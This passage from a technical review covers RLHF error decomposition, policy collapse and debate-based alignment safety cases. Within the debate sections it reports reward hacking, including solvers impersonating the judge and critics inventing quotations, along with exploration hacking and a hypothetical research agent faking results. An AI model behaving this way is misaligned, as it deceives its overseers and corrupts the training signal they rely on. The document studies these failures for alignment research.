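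| Late | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The early and late checkpoints are equally far behind the comparator, the early one because it has had too little training and the late one because it has had too much. By the late checkpoint, the optimization error is negative because the policy scores higher than the comparator under the learned reward.

Each family of theorems limits part of the gap and takes the rest for granted.

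| Result | What it limits | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the logistic loss | Ranking errors on the compared pairs | The policy's responses resemble those pairs, and training finds a good policy |
| KL and chi-squared bounds | Overrating of the trained policy | The policy's learned reward is high |
| χPO | Both reward errors, if the data cover the comparator | Training finds the minimum of the loss |
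| Trust-region bounds | Optimization error, one update at a time | The learned reward is correct |
| Shared optimum of DPO and RLHF | Optimization error of the exact solution | Training reaches that solution |

Even exact training with a KL penalty leaves some optimization error. The comparator's learned reward can exceed the trained policy's by up to $\beta$ times the difference between their KL divergences from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the comparator's KL divergence is 10 nats larger, its learned reward can be up to 1 higher.

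### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The split depends on the scale of the learned reward. Suppose a reward model divides every true reward by 10, so it still ranks all responses correctly. If the comparator's true reward is 0.8 and the trained policy's is 0.5, the performance gap is 0.3, but the optimization error is only 0.03. The other 0.27 is reward error, because the learned reward is 0.72 too low for the comparator and 0.45 too low for the trained policy. A small optimization error can therefore leave a large gap in true reward.

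Training on such a reward model is also slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that policy-gradient training needs time at least of order $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. Here $V$ is the variance of the learned reward among the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound is ten times larger. The bound applies to gains in the true reward as well as the learned one.

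When likely responses get similar rewards, the gradient is small because there is little reason to favor one over another. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, since a small gradient alone would not rule out a rapid speed-up later. The theorem covers any language model that produces tokens with a softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitesimal steps, and its hidden constants depend on the network and the response length.

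Razin and colleagues show that, for policies with a separate adjustable score for each response, training with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward. Training can raise it quickly even when the reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as the model gives one good response a much higher reward than everything else.

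They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking of responses but shrank the differences between their rewards. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of reward variance and a combined accuracy measure had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy means little.

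More surprisingly, training on some of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, at least for the first couple of passes. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards leveled off sooner and could reverse.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would also move the optimum of KL-penalized training as if the penalty were 10 times weaker. The new optimum would be further from the reference policy, where the reward model is less reliable. High variance also does not help if the rewards are wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward but not in true reward.

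### Losing the best response while the reward rises

Upper bounds on the optimization error exist too. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that developers can compute the true reward and that it is linear in known features. They therefore split the gap into concentration, optimization and generalization errors, with no reward error. The part of their bound that depends on the number of steps $T$ shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ for gradient ascent and $T^{-1/8}$ for its stochastic version, so halving it takes 16 and 256 times as many steps, respectively.

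To derive these rates, Li and colleagues go from a small gradient to a small optimization error by dividing by the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' covariance under the trained policy. If the policy has almost stopped producing responses that differ in some feature, this eigenvalue is close to zero, so a tiny gradient is not evidence that training is nearly done.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that policy gradients can lead to this situation from a good starting point. They measure a policy's coverage by the average number of samples needed to draw a best response. For the base model, this number equals the coverage coefficient of a policy that keeps only the base model's best responses.

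Their toy setting has a single prompt. The base model assigns probability 1/6 to the best response, which has reward 1, and 1/3 to a runner-up with reward $1-3\varepsilon$. The remaining half is split equally among at least $1/\varepsilon$ worthless responses. Each response has its own score and the gradients are exact, so neither shared parameters nor sampling noise can cause the failure.

The theorem covers every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, every learning rate $\alpha$ up to 1/5 and every strength of KL penalty to the base model, including none. Let $T$ be a step from which the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward. Then at some earlier step,

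$$\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best})} > \frac{1}{7}\,e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

The expected reward rises throughout the phase in which the best response becomes this rare.

Without a penalty, each step changes a response's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. The runner-up starts out twice as likely as the best response, so its score rises about twice as fast. As the worthless responses become less likely, the runner-up takes nearly all the probability and the average reward approaches $1-3\varepsilon$. The best response's reward is still slightly above average, but its probability is now so low that its score barely changes.

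The exponential takes effect only at very small $\varepsilon$. The table uses the largest permitted learning rate, 0.2.

| $\varepsilon$ | Best response becomes rarer than | Steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 388 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10 billion | 57 billion |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the theorem is vacuous, because the best response starts with a probability of 1 in 6. Sampling from the base model and keeping the highest-reward response would take six samples on average to find it.

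For training without a penalty, the paper proves a much larger lower bound, about $4 \times 10^{25}$ steps at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, compared with 680 with one. Under the theorem, a KL penalty could therefore still help a great deal. The loss in reward is also small in this construction, because a policy stuck on the runner-up has an optimization error of only $3\varepsilon$, or 0.003 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. It matters more that the best response becomes very unlikely if developers later want to sample it or train on it.

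### Resetting the reference policy

A fixed KL penalty cannot prevent the collapse because it has to be weak. In the toy setting, $\beta$ must be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$ for training to settle within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. A penalty this weak has little effect on the policy until the best response has become very rare.

Huang and colleagues propose a strong penalty with a moving reference. After each round of training, the current policy becomes the new reference. If every round with a penalty coefficient of $1/\eta$ reaches its exact optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is

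$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\eta\, r(x,y)}.$$

The best responses then never lose probability, and the gap to the highest reward is at most $\log C/(\eta t)$, where $C$ is the base model's coverage.

Their main theorem allows for imperfect rounds. The final gap after $T$ rounds is at most $\log(2C)/(\eta T)$ if each round ends within a KL divergence of

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

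of its exact optimum. For most prompts, the best responses also keep at least half of their original probability throughout. With $C=6$ and $\eta=1$, a gap of 0.01 takes 249 rounds. Each must end within about 0.000000006 nats of its optimum, and the promise about the best responses covers at least 80% of prompts. Real programs commonly take one to four gradient steps per round and do not measure this distance.

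For policies that are linear in fixed features, the paper's bound on the total number of gradient steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is a billion steps at $\varepsilon=0.001$, so the theorems prove an advantage over the fixed penalty only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0001. In the simulation, the advantage appears at a larger $\varepsilon$. With the runner-up's reward lowered to 0.8 and the best response starting at a probability of 1 in 16, training with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps cut this to 2,911 steps, and resetting every 10 steps cut it to 520.

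Huang and colleagues also argue that online DPO is prone to the same collapse, because it keeps a fixed reference and has the same solution as the KL-penalized objective. This conclusion does not follow from the theorem, because the collapse happens during training, before the policy reaches the shared solution.

The analysis assumes that the reward is correct, and this assumption puts resets in conflict with the bounds on reward error. The formula for $\pi_t$ shows that exact training with $t$ resets ends at the same policy as training with a single penalty that is $t$ times weaker. After the 249 rounds in the example, the effective coefficient is 0.004. If $r$ is a learned reward, the theorem's guarantee on the probability of the "best" responses applies to those with the highest learned reward, which may be the reward model's worst mistakes.

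The usual monitoring logs the policy's divergence from the latest reference, which can miss growth in the reward error. Suppose learned rewards are normally distributed and each round moves the policy 0.1 nats from its current reference. After 10 rounds the policy is 10 nats from the base model, because the divergence from the base model grows with the square of the number of rounds. The sub-Gaussian bound on the shift in the mean reward error grows from $0.45s$ to $4.5s$, while the logged divergence stays at 0.1 nats.

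Resets are therefore easier to justify when a reliable program checks the answers than when a reward model scores them. DeepSeekMath, which trains a mathematics model, resets the reference policy when it retrains the reward model. This is a sensible compromise if the new comparisons include responses from the new reference policy, since annotators have then checked the kind of responses the policy will produce at the start. But retraining on the policy's own responses makes the terms of the identity depend on each other.

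### When the policy generates the reward model's data

A developer can study the reward errors and the optimization error separately when the reward model is fixed. But in iterative RLHF, the policy's responses become training data for the next reward model, so reducing the optimization error also changes both reward errors.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's outputs. They calculate the gradient of the reward that the policy would receive after this retraining. It equals an ordinary policy gradient with the reward

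$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \bar g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(x,y).$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the reward model's loss on one response, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the learned reward over the policy's outputs. The added "steering" term estimates how training the reward model on a response would change the average reward the policy receives. Standard training omits this term and treats the reward model as fixed.

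Whether including the term helps depends on how the reward model learns. Suppose annotators give each response a numerical score, and the reward model minimizes squared error and can shift all its outputs by a constant. After exact retraining, its average error on the current policy's responses is zero. A policy that maximizes the model's reward after retraining therefore also maximizes the true reward. A standard update lacks this protection because it moves the policy toward whatever the current reward model overrates, and retraining corrects the model only afterward.

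Comparisons give no such assurance, because fitting them does not force the average error to zero. A policy could then gain by making the reward model overrate it. Gauthier and colleagues themselves describe the exact term as a bonus for responses that push the reward model toward overestimating them. Their practical method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), uses a simpler correction. For squared error it subtracts a multiple of

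$$\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla \hat r(x,y) \rVert^2,$$

which lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. This requires the true reward. A version without it estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in the last update.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that retraining has a single outcome. In a small simulation, the loss was not strongly convex at any of the 81 checkpoints the researchers examined. The simpler correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one with $H^{-1}$ (average cosine similarity 0.96). But without strong convexity, the formula with $H^{-1}$ may not describe what retraining does, so this agreement is weak support for either version.

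In that simulation, the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions and the true reward peaks at one location. The reward model is a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 samples. Standard training first approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true reward converged to it. Enlarging the reward model to 256 units per layer also largely solved the problem for standard training, as did keeping all past samples. Extending the memory of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

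These results are consistent with the finding by Kim, Yun and colleagues that fresh comparisons speed up DPO, because their theorem assumes that the model class can represent the true preferences. In the simulation, fresh data caused problems when the reward model was too small to fit the true reward everywhere and no longer had the samples that would have corrected it elsewhere.

The language model experiment is less conclusive. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, selecting one of eight responses to learn from in each round. They retrained only the last layer of the reward model, using preferences from a frozen copy of the language model. Another model compared the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

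| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| FPO with estimated errors, against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with true preferences, against estimated errors | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The version with true preferences uses the preference model to choose among the eight responses, and standard training does not, so better information may explain part of that version's advantage. The version that developers could use in practice has a one-sided p-value of 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided. It also lost to the version with true preferences by a slightly wider margin than standard training did, which makes a real advantage over standard training doubtful.

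## Splitting the case for debate into separately supported claims

The three-term identity splits a policy's shortfall into parts, but the two reward errors among them still involve the true reward. On questions too hard for humans to judge, the true reward is unknown, so nobody can directly test whether a system answers honestly. In some alignment arguments, researchers replace the claim that the system is honest with several narrower claims that they might prove or test separately.

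*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. In recursive versions, the debaters break a claim into subclaims, choose one, and repeat until they reach a subclaim simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge therefore sees a single path through a large tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can reach correct answers to much harder problems this way, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

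### Four claims in place of one

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate training. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. Developers then reset the data center.

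The safety case for debate, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, rests on four claims. First, training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing its policy. Second, in any such equilibrium the agent's answers are nearly always correct. Third, the agent's error rate stays low during deployment. Fourth, the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

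| Claim | What has to be true | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Debaters with realistic computing power can play an equilibrium | Theorem |
| | Training has stopped improving the debaters | Empirical |
| | No much better strategies remain unexplored | Open |
| Equilibrium | Debate gives nearly the same answers as the complete argument tree | Theorem |
| | Human judges, and the model that imitates them, make few systematic errors | Empirical |
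| | The complete tree leads to true answers, even after small changes to its inputs | Open |
| Deployment | Continued training keeps the error rate low | Theorem for convex losses, open for neural networks |
| Tolerance | Serious harm takes many bad actions, and the agent is unlikely to take that many | Threat modeling and a calculation |

The argument needs all four claims. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 66%. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques and suggest combining it with independent evidence, such as studies of the model's internal workings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system, while safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

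### Flaws that neither debater can find

The second claim is about whether debate reaches the same answers as a hypothetical process that expands the whole argument tree and has judges decide every branch. No one could run this process in practice, but debate might match its answers if strong debaters always steer toward their opponent's mistakes. This argument fails if the debaters cannot find those mistakes.

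In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this happened when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. In a version of their simplest example, the question is whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes, and a fast test shows that it is not prime, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into nine ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of these nine subclaims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. An opponent who guesses at random in each of five rounds of such divisions has a 1 in 59,049 chance of finding the flaw.

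An honest argument can look the same to a judge as an obfuscated one. If a correct argument has thousands of steps that must all hold, a dishonest opponent can say that at least one is probably wrong. Every step the judge checks will be correct, but so will nearly every step of an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search for flaws or that would still hold if a few steps were wrong.

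### The prover-estimator theorem

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that assumes robustness. In its protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judge decides the last one. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if the direction it named was right, and loses points if the direction was wrong.

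In the factoring example, the estimator can assign probabilities as if exactly one of the nine subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has an 8/9 probability of being true. If the prover picks one and challenges 8/9 as too low, it gains 1/9 in eight cases out of nine and loses 8/9 in the other. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from obfuscation.

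But an estimator could also attack a correct argument by casting slight doubt on every step. To protect honest provers, the theorem requires their arguments to be $\rho$-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose a conclusion follows the majority of nine studies, and six support it. The conclusion changes only if at least two of those six are wrong, so $\rho=3$. If the conclusion instead needs all nine steps to hold, as in a mathematical proof, $\rho=9$.

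Suppose an honest prover can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it correctly, and the debate has $d$ levels. The prover's expected payoff is then at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. Conversely, for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where a smaller $\eta$ requires more computation by the estimator. A prover that gives more wrong answers therefore earns less against a good estimator.

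The prover therefore answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium where it commits to its strategy first. This holds if neither player can gain as much as $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ by switching strategy, and if each premise about the argument fails on at most that fraction of questions. With $\rho=3$ and five levels, both limits are about 0.000014 for a guarantee of 95% accuracy, although the payoff from the last round alone can be as large as 1. With $\rho=9$, the limits are about 0.00000002.

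Another difficulty is how much computation the estimator may need. In the proof, it assigns a probability to every combination of answers, so each extra subclaim multiplies the theorem's upper bound on its computation by about eight. In the example with nine studies and five levels, that bound is about $10^{20}$ operations per bit of the question, ignoring constants, while the complete tree has only 59,049 leaves. A real estimator might need far less, but at these values the theorem doesn't prove that debate saves any computation.

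Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. If every available argument for a true answer is unstable, an honest prover may lose, but the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff still holds. The first version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers, now coauthors, found and fixed the mistake.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. The second debater wins at once if it shows that the argument is too unstable. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Each debate then exposes a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, on every question rather than on average. With $\rho=3$ and five levels, about 730 debates are enough to catch a false answer 95% of the time. They also prove that any protocol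 that relies only on human judgments, without information about how people reach them, needs on the order of $\rho^d$ judgments. If all nine steps must hold at every level, $\rho^d$ is the size of the whole tree, 59,049.

Both theorems define the correct answer as the one that follows from human judgments at the leaves of the tree. They therefore support the claim that debate gives the same answer as the complete tree, but not the claim that the judges are right.

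### Can training reach the equilibrium?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct their estimator with a form of gradient descent that needs the correct answers at every step. They point out that nobody could run this procedure. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training will find one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, looked for signs of convergence in a simpler game. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the run, later versions no longer did consistently better. This suggests training had settled, but a better strategy could still exist, because each version faced only opponents from the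 same run.

Checking the theorem's own condition would be much harder. If payoffs in prover-estimator debate had a standard deviation of 0.1, estimating the average payoff with a standard error of 0.000014 would take about 53 million debates.

Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain high-reward strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, a major gap in their argument. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that would expose its opponent. One proposed test is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it probably didn't depend on the estimator holding back. But the reward would also hardly fall if the estimator kept holding back during the extra training, which is a real possibility when both debaters are copies of one model.

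Kenton and colleagues ran a milder test by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. However, the instructed model still gave some correct answers at the start, which training could reinforce. If a model deliberately avoided correct answers, training would have none to reinforce.

### Does winning mean being right?

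Honesty is advantageous at the equilibrium only if the judge rewards it. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver on the judge's verdicts without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Training on the reference answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3% accuracy.

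But the critic did not become honest. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, exploiting the judge's bias toward them. With a limit, it still learned to nitpick correct solutions, even when told to confirm them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Debate improved the answers, but Buhl and colleagues require an equilibrium in which both debaters are honest.

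*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the judge's verdicts in five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, without training any of the models. In three pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of incorrect answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge and debate made no difference. Developers could check for these conditions before training, but measuring whether the critic is better than the judge requires questions with known answers.

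In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a debater that wins more often is also more accurate. They imitated training by sampling several arguments and keeping the most successful. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little.

The safety case also relies on a model that simulates human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that a weaker AI judge is a poor substitute for a human one.

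Experiments with mathematics and code are convenient because researchers can check the answers. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend on every step. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that debate works for the reason given in their theorem.

### Low stakes and the accumulation of errors

A low average error rate is enough only if no small group of decisions matters much. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, makes this condition precise. Let $u$ be the most that a single decision can change the total outcome, $k$ the number of decisions before developers can retrain the model on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The stakes are low if $uk$ is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect objective, a model that keeps training on its latest decisions should lose, compared with an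 aligned model, at most on the order of

$$u k \sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The model may behave badly when its inputs change, but retraining corrects it before the harm becomes large. Christiano notes that the proof needs a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and argues that a similar bound should hold for them anyway.

Debate does not provide a perfect objective, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term, $u\varepsilon' T$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate at the equilibrium. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and retraining on the same objective does not reduce it. With $\varepsilon'=0.001$ and $k=1$, and ignoring constants, it exceeds the first term after a million decisions. Serious harm can therefore build up from minor errors. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in this way through many small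 changes that humans do not understand.

If a single error can be irreversible, the argument fails much sooner, because $u$ can be as large as everything at stake, which makes the bound vacuous. At an error rate of 0.1% per decision, 1,000 independent decisions have a 63% chance of including at least one error. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about 0.001%.

Buhl and colleagues therefore choose a setting in which serious harm should take several bad actions, and they conservatively treat every error as the most harmful action available to the agent. If harm takes five bad actions and errors are independent, the same 1,000 decisions have only a 0.4% chance of including at least five errors. But a bound on the average error rate does not guarantee that errors are independent. If errors always came in groups of five, a fifth of all such runs could contain five errors with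 the same average error rate.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect correlated errors in research by AI agents that share weights, training processes and data. Correlation also weakens the final check in the safety case. In that check, a separately trained version of the model debates each paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a bias in the judge lets a false paper pass one debate, the paper will probably pass the others too, much as reward models in an ensemble share errors from their common training data.

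*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also points out that alignment research lacks the safe feedback loops that correct mistakes in most other fields. This makes it doubtful that such research is a low-stakes use of AI. A single flawed paper could persuade developers to deploy a more dangerous system, even if the agent that wrote it never left its data center.

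## How often the assumptions are checked, and how to check them

Apparently no one has published an audit of how often alignment researchers check the assumptions of the theorems behind their methods. The closest evidence comes from reviews of other kinds of papers, conference checklists for authors, and experiments in related fields that compare theory with practice.

### Audits and checklists

*NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) reviewed papers on supervised learning, in which models learn from labeled examples. It found that 91% had no comparison with random guessing and only 3% formally tested whether one method beat another. The review covered experimental evidence, not the assumptions of theorems.

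Older fields don't often report checking their assumptions either. Many clinical trials assume that a treatment multiplies the risk of death or relapse by the same factor throughout the trial. *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data* found that only 4 of 115 trial reports mentioned testing this assumption. In linguistics, psychology and education, probably fewer than a quarter of studies report any check of their statistical assumptions, according to research cited in *Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing*.

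NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers that lack a completed checklist. Authors must say whether they have stated every assumption of their theorems and given complete proofs. An item on limitations encourages them to consider how their assumptions might fail in practice and what would follow. No item requires them to measure whether the assumptions hold, and they may answer "no" to an item if they justify it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences, uses nearly the same wording about limitations. The AI conference IJCAI, in its guide *Reproducibility*, expects authors to state their assumptions but not to test them.

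NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of theory papers that experiments are unnecessary and that they should weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature. This is reasonable for mathematics, but it lets a premise become standard without anyone testing it. AAAI's 2025 checklist went further by asking whether "all theoretical claims are demonstrated empirically to hold", but an experiment in which a theorem's conclusion holds is not evidence that its premises are true.

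The checklists also don't cover theorems taken from other papers. The NeurIPS item on assumptions applies only to papers with their own theoretical results. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) answers "not applicable" because its equations are definitions. A paper that trains a model on a loss because other researchers proved a bound for it could give the same answer.

Disclosure still has some value. Li, Yi and colleagues warn that applying their RLHF guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecified models could lead people to underestimate alignment errors. But a developer cannot tell from such a warning how large the errors might be.

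### Theory against practice in neighboring fields

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested the premises behind proofs that training algorithms converge. One such premise is convexity, which roughly means that the loss surface is bowl-shaped. Neural networks violate it, so the researchers instead measured the quantity that the proofs take from it. With $F$ the loss, $x_t$ the parameters at step $t$ and $x^\star$ the end of an earlier training run, this is

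$$K = \frac{\sum_t \langle \nabla F(x_t),\, x_t - x^\star\rangle}{\sum_t \big(F(x_t) - F(x^\star)\big)}.$$

Convexity guarantees that $K$ is at least 1. If $K$ is between 0 and 1, the usual proof still works, but the bound is multiplied by $1/K$. $K$ stayed above 0.5 for a small image classifier and above 0.1 for the language model BERT, but it was negative for GPT-2. None of the assumptions that Tran and colleagues tested reliably explained how well training went.

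In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) compared theoretical bounds with the number of steps PPO needed to find an optimal policy in 155 games and gridworlds. They listed every state of each one so that they could compute the bounds exactly. The last column gives the typical factor by which a bound differed from the actual number of steps.

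| What the bound depends on | Rank correlation with PPO | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 72 billion |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million |
| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 |

The paper introduces the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps an agent must plan exhaustively if it judges everything after that by random play. The table also shows that a bound can be fairly close in size and still be a poor guide to which tasks are hard, as the bound based on the number of states is. This kind of comparison can't be made for alignment training because nobody could list all the states of a language task.

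### A tally of twelve papers

The next table covers twelve papers from earlier sections, each with a theorem about an alignment objective or penalty. The sample draws on several families of results and is not representative, since papers that measured something interesting were more likely to be included. The entries are one reader's judgments. A "no" means only that the reader found no such measurement, so an overlooked result in an appendix could change it.

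| Paper | Premises stated | Any premise measured | Bound computed at the experiment's own values | Trained on the loss in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | Partly | No | No bound | Yes |
| *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Huang and colleagues (χPO) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kang | Yes | Yes | Rate only | Yes |
| *Catastrophic Goodhart* | Yes | Partly | No | No training |
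| *Correlated Proxies* | Yes | Partly | No | Roughly |
| Liu and colleagues (max-min) | Yes | Partly | Yes, at assumed correlations | Roughly |
| Li, Liu and colleagues (TRM) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qi and colleagues (DPPO) | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| *SPG* | Yes | No | No | No |
| *DiPOD* | Yes | In a toy model | No | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues (FPO) | Yes | Yes | No bound | No |

Nine of the twelve measured something related to a premise, which is better than the figures from medicine and social science might suggest. However, in all four papers with a plain "yes" in that column, the premise turned out to be false in at least some cases. (One of these is the condition in *Conditional Equivalence*, which DPO does not actually need.)

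Only Liu and colleagues put values from their own experiments into the bound, and the result was negative in every setting they tried. In seven papers, the training loss differed, or probably differed, from the one in the theorem, often because the exact version was unstable or required too much compute.

### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, a developer samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and computes each one's log-probability under both policies. Exponentiating the difference gives the density ratio $w_i$. The effective sample size is

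$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{C^{\pi}},$$

which is roughly how many responses from the new policy would be as informative as these $n$. The check takes one pass through each model per response and no human labels.

The formula for effective sample size can fail badly. In the two-response case from the first section, a sample of 500 will probably miss the rare response. Every ratio is then 0.5, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 500, the best possible value, when the correct figure is 2. The same sample is enough to detect the problem. Density ratios must average 1 under the reference policy, and here they average 0.5, so the sample is missing half of the new policy's probability. Sampling from the new policy and averaging $w$ directly is safer, since half of that policy's responses have a ratio of 500.

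This average is also hard to estimate when the policies are far apart. Suppose the log ratios are normally distributed and the KL divergence is 10 nats. The coverage coefficient is then about 485 million, and half of it comes from responses that the new policy produces only about once in 260,000 samples. The average log ratio is much easier to estimate, and it gives a lower bound because $C^{\pi}$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, or about 22,000 here.

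### Estimating the tails of reward errors

The tail check in *Catastrophic Goodhart* takes little compute. Sampling, scoring and plotting took about 5 hours on one high-end GPU, and the search for high-reward sequences took another 8.

One of its statistics is the Hill estimator. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, it is

$$H_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{X_{i}}{X_{k+1}}.$$

A developer computes $H_k$ for many values of $k$ to see whether it settles near a constant. The result depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. A score of 4 with a cutoff of 2 contributes 0.69, but adding 10 to every reward raises the cutoff to 12 and reduces that contribution to 0.15. Preference data don't determine the zero point, so developers should repeat the calculation with several different constants added to the rewards.

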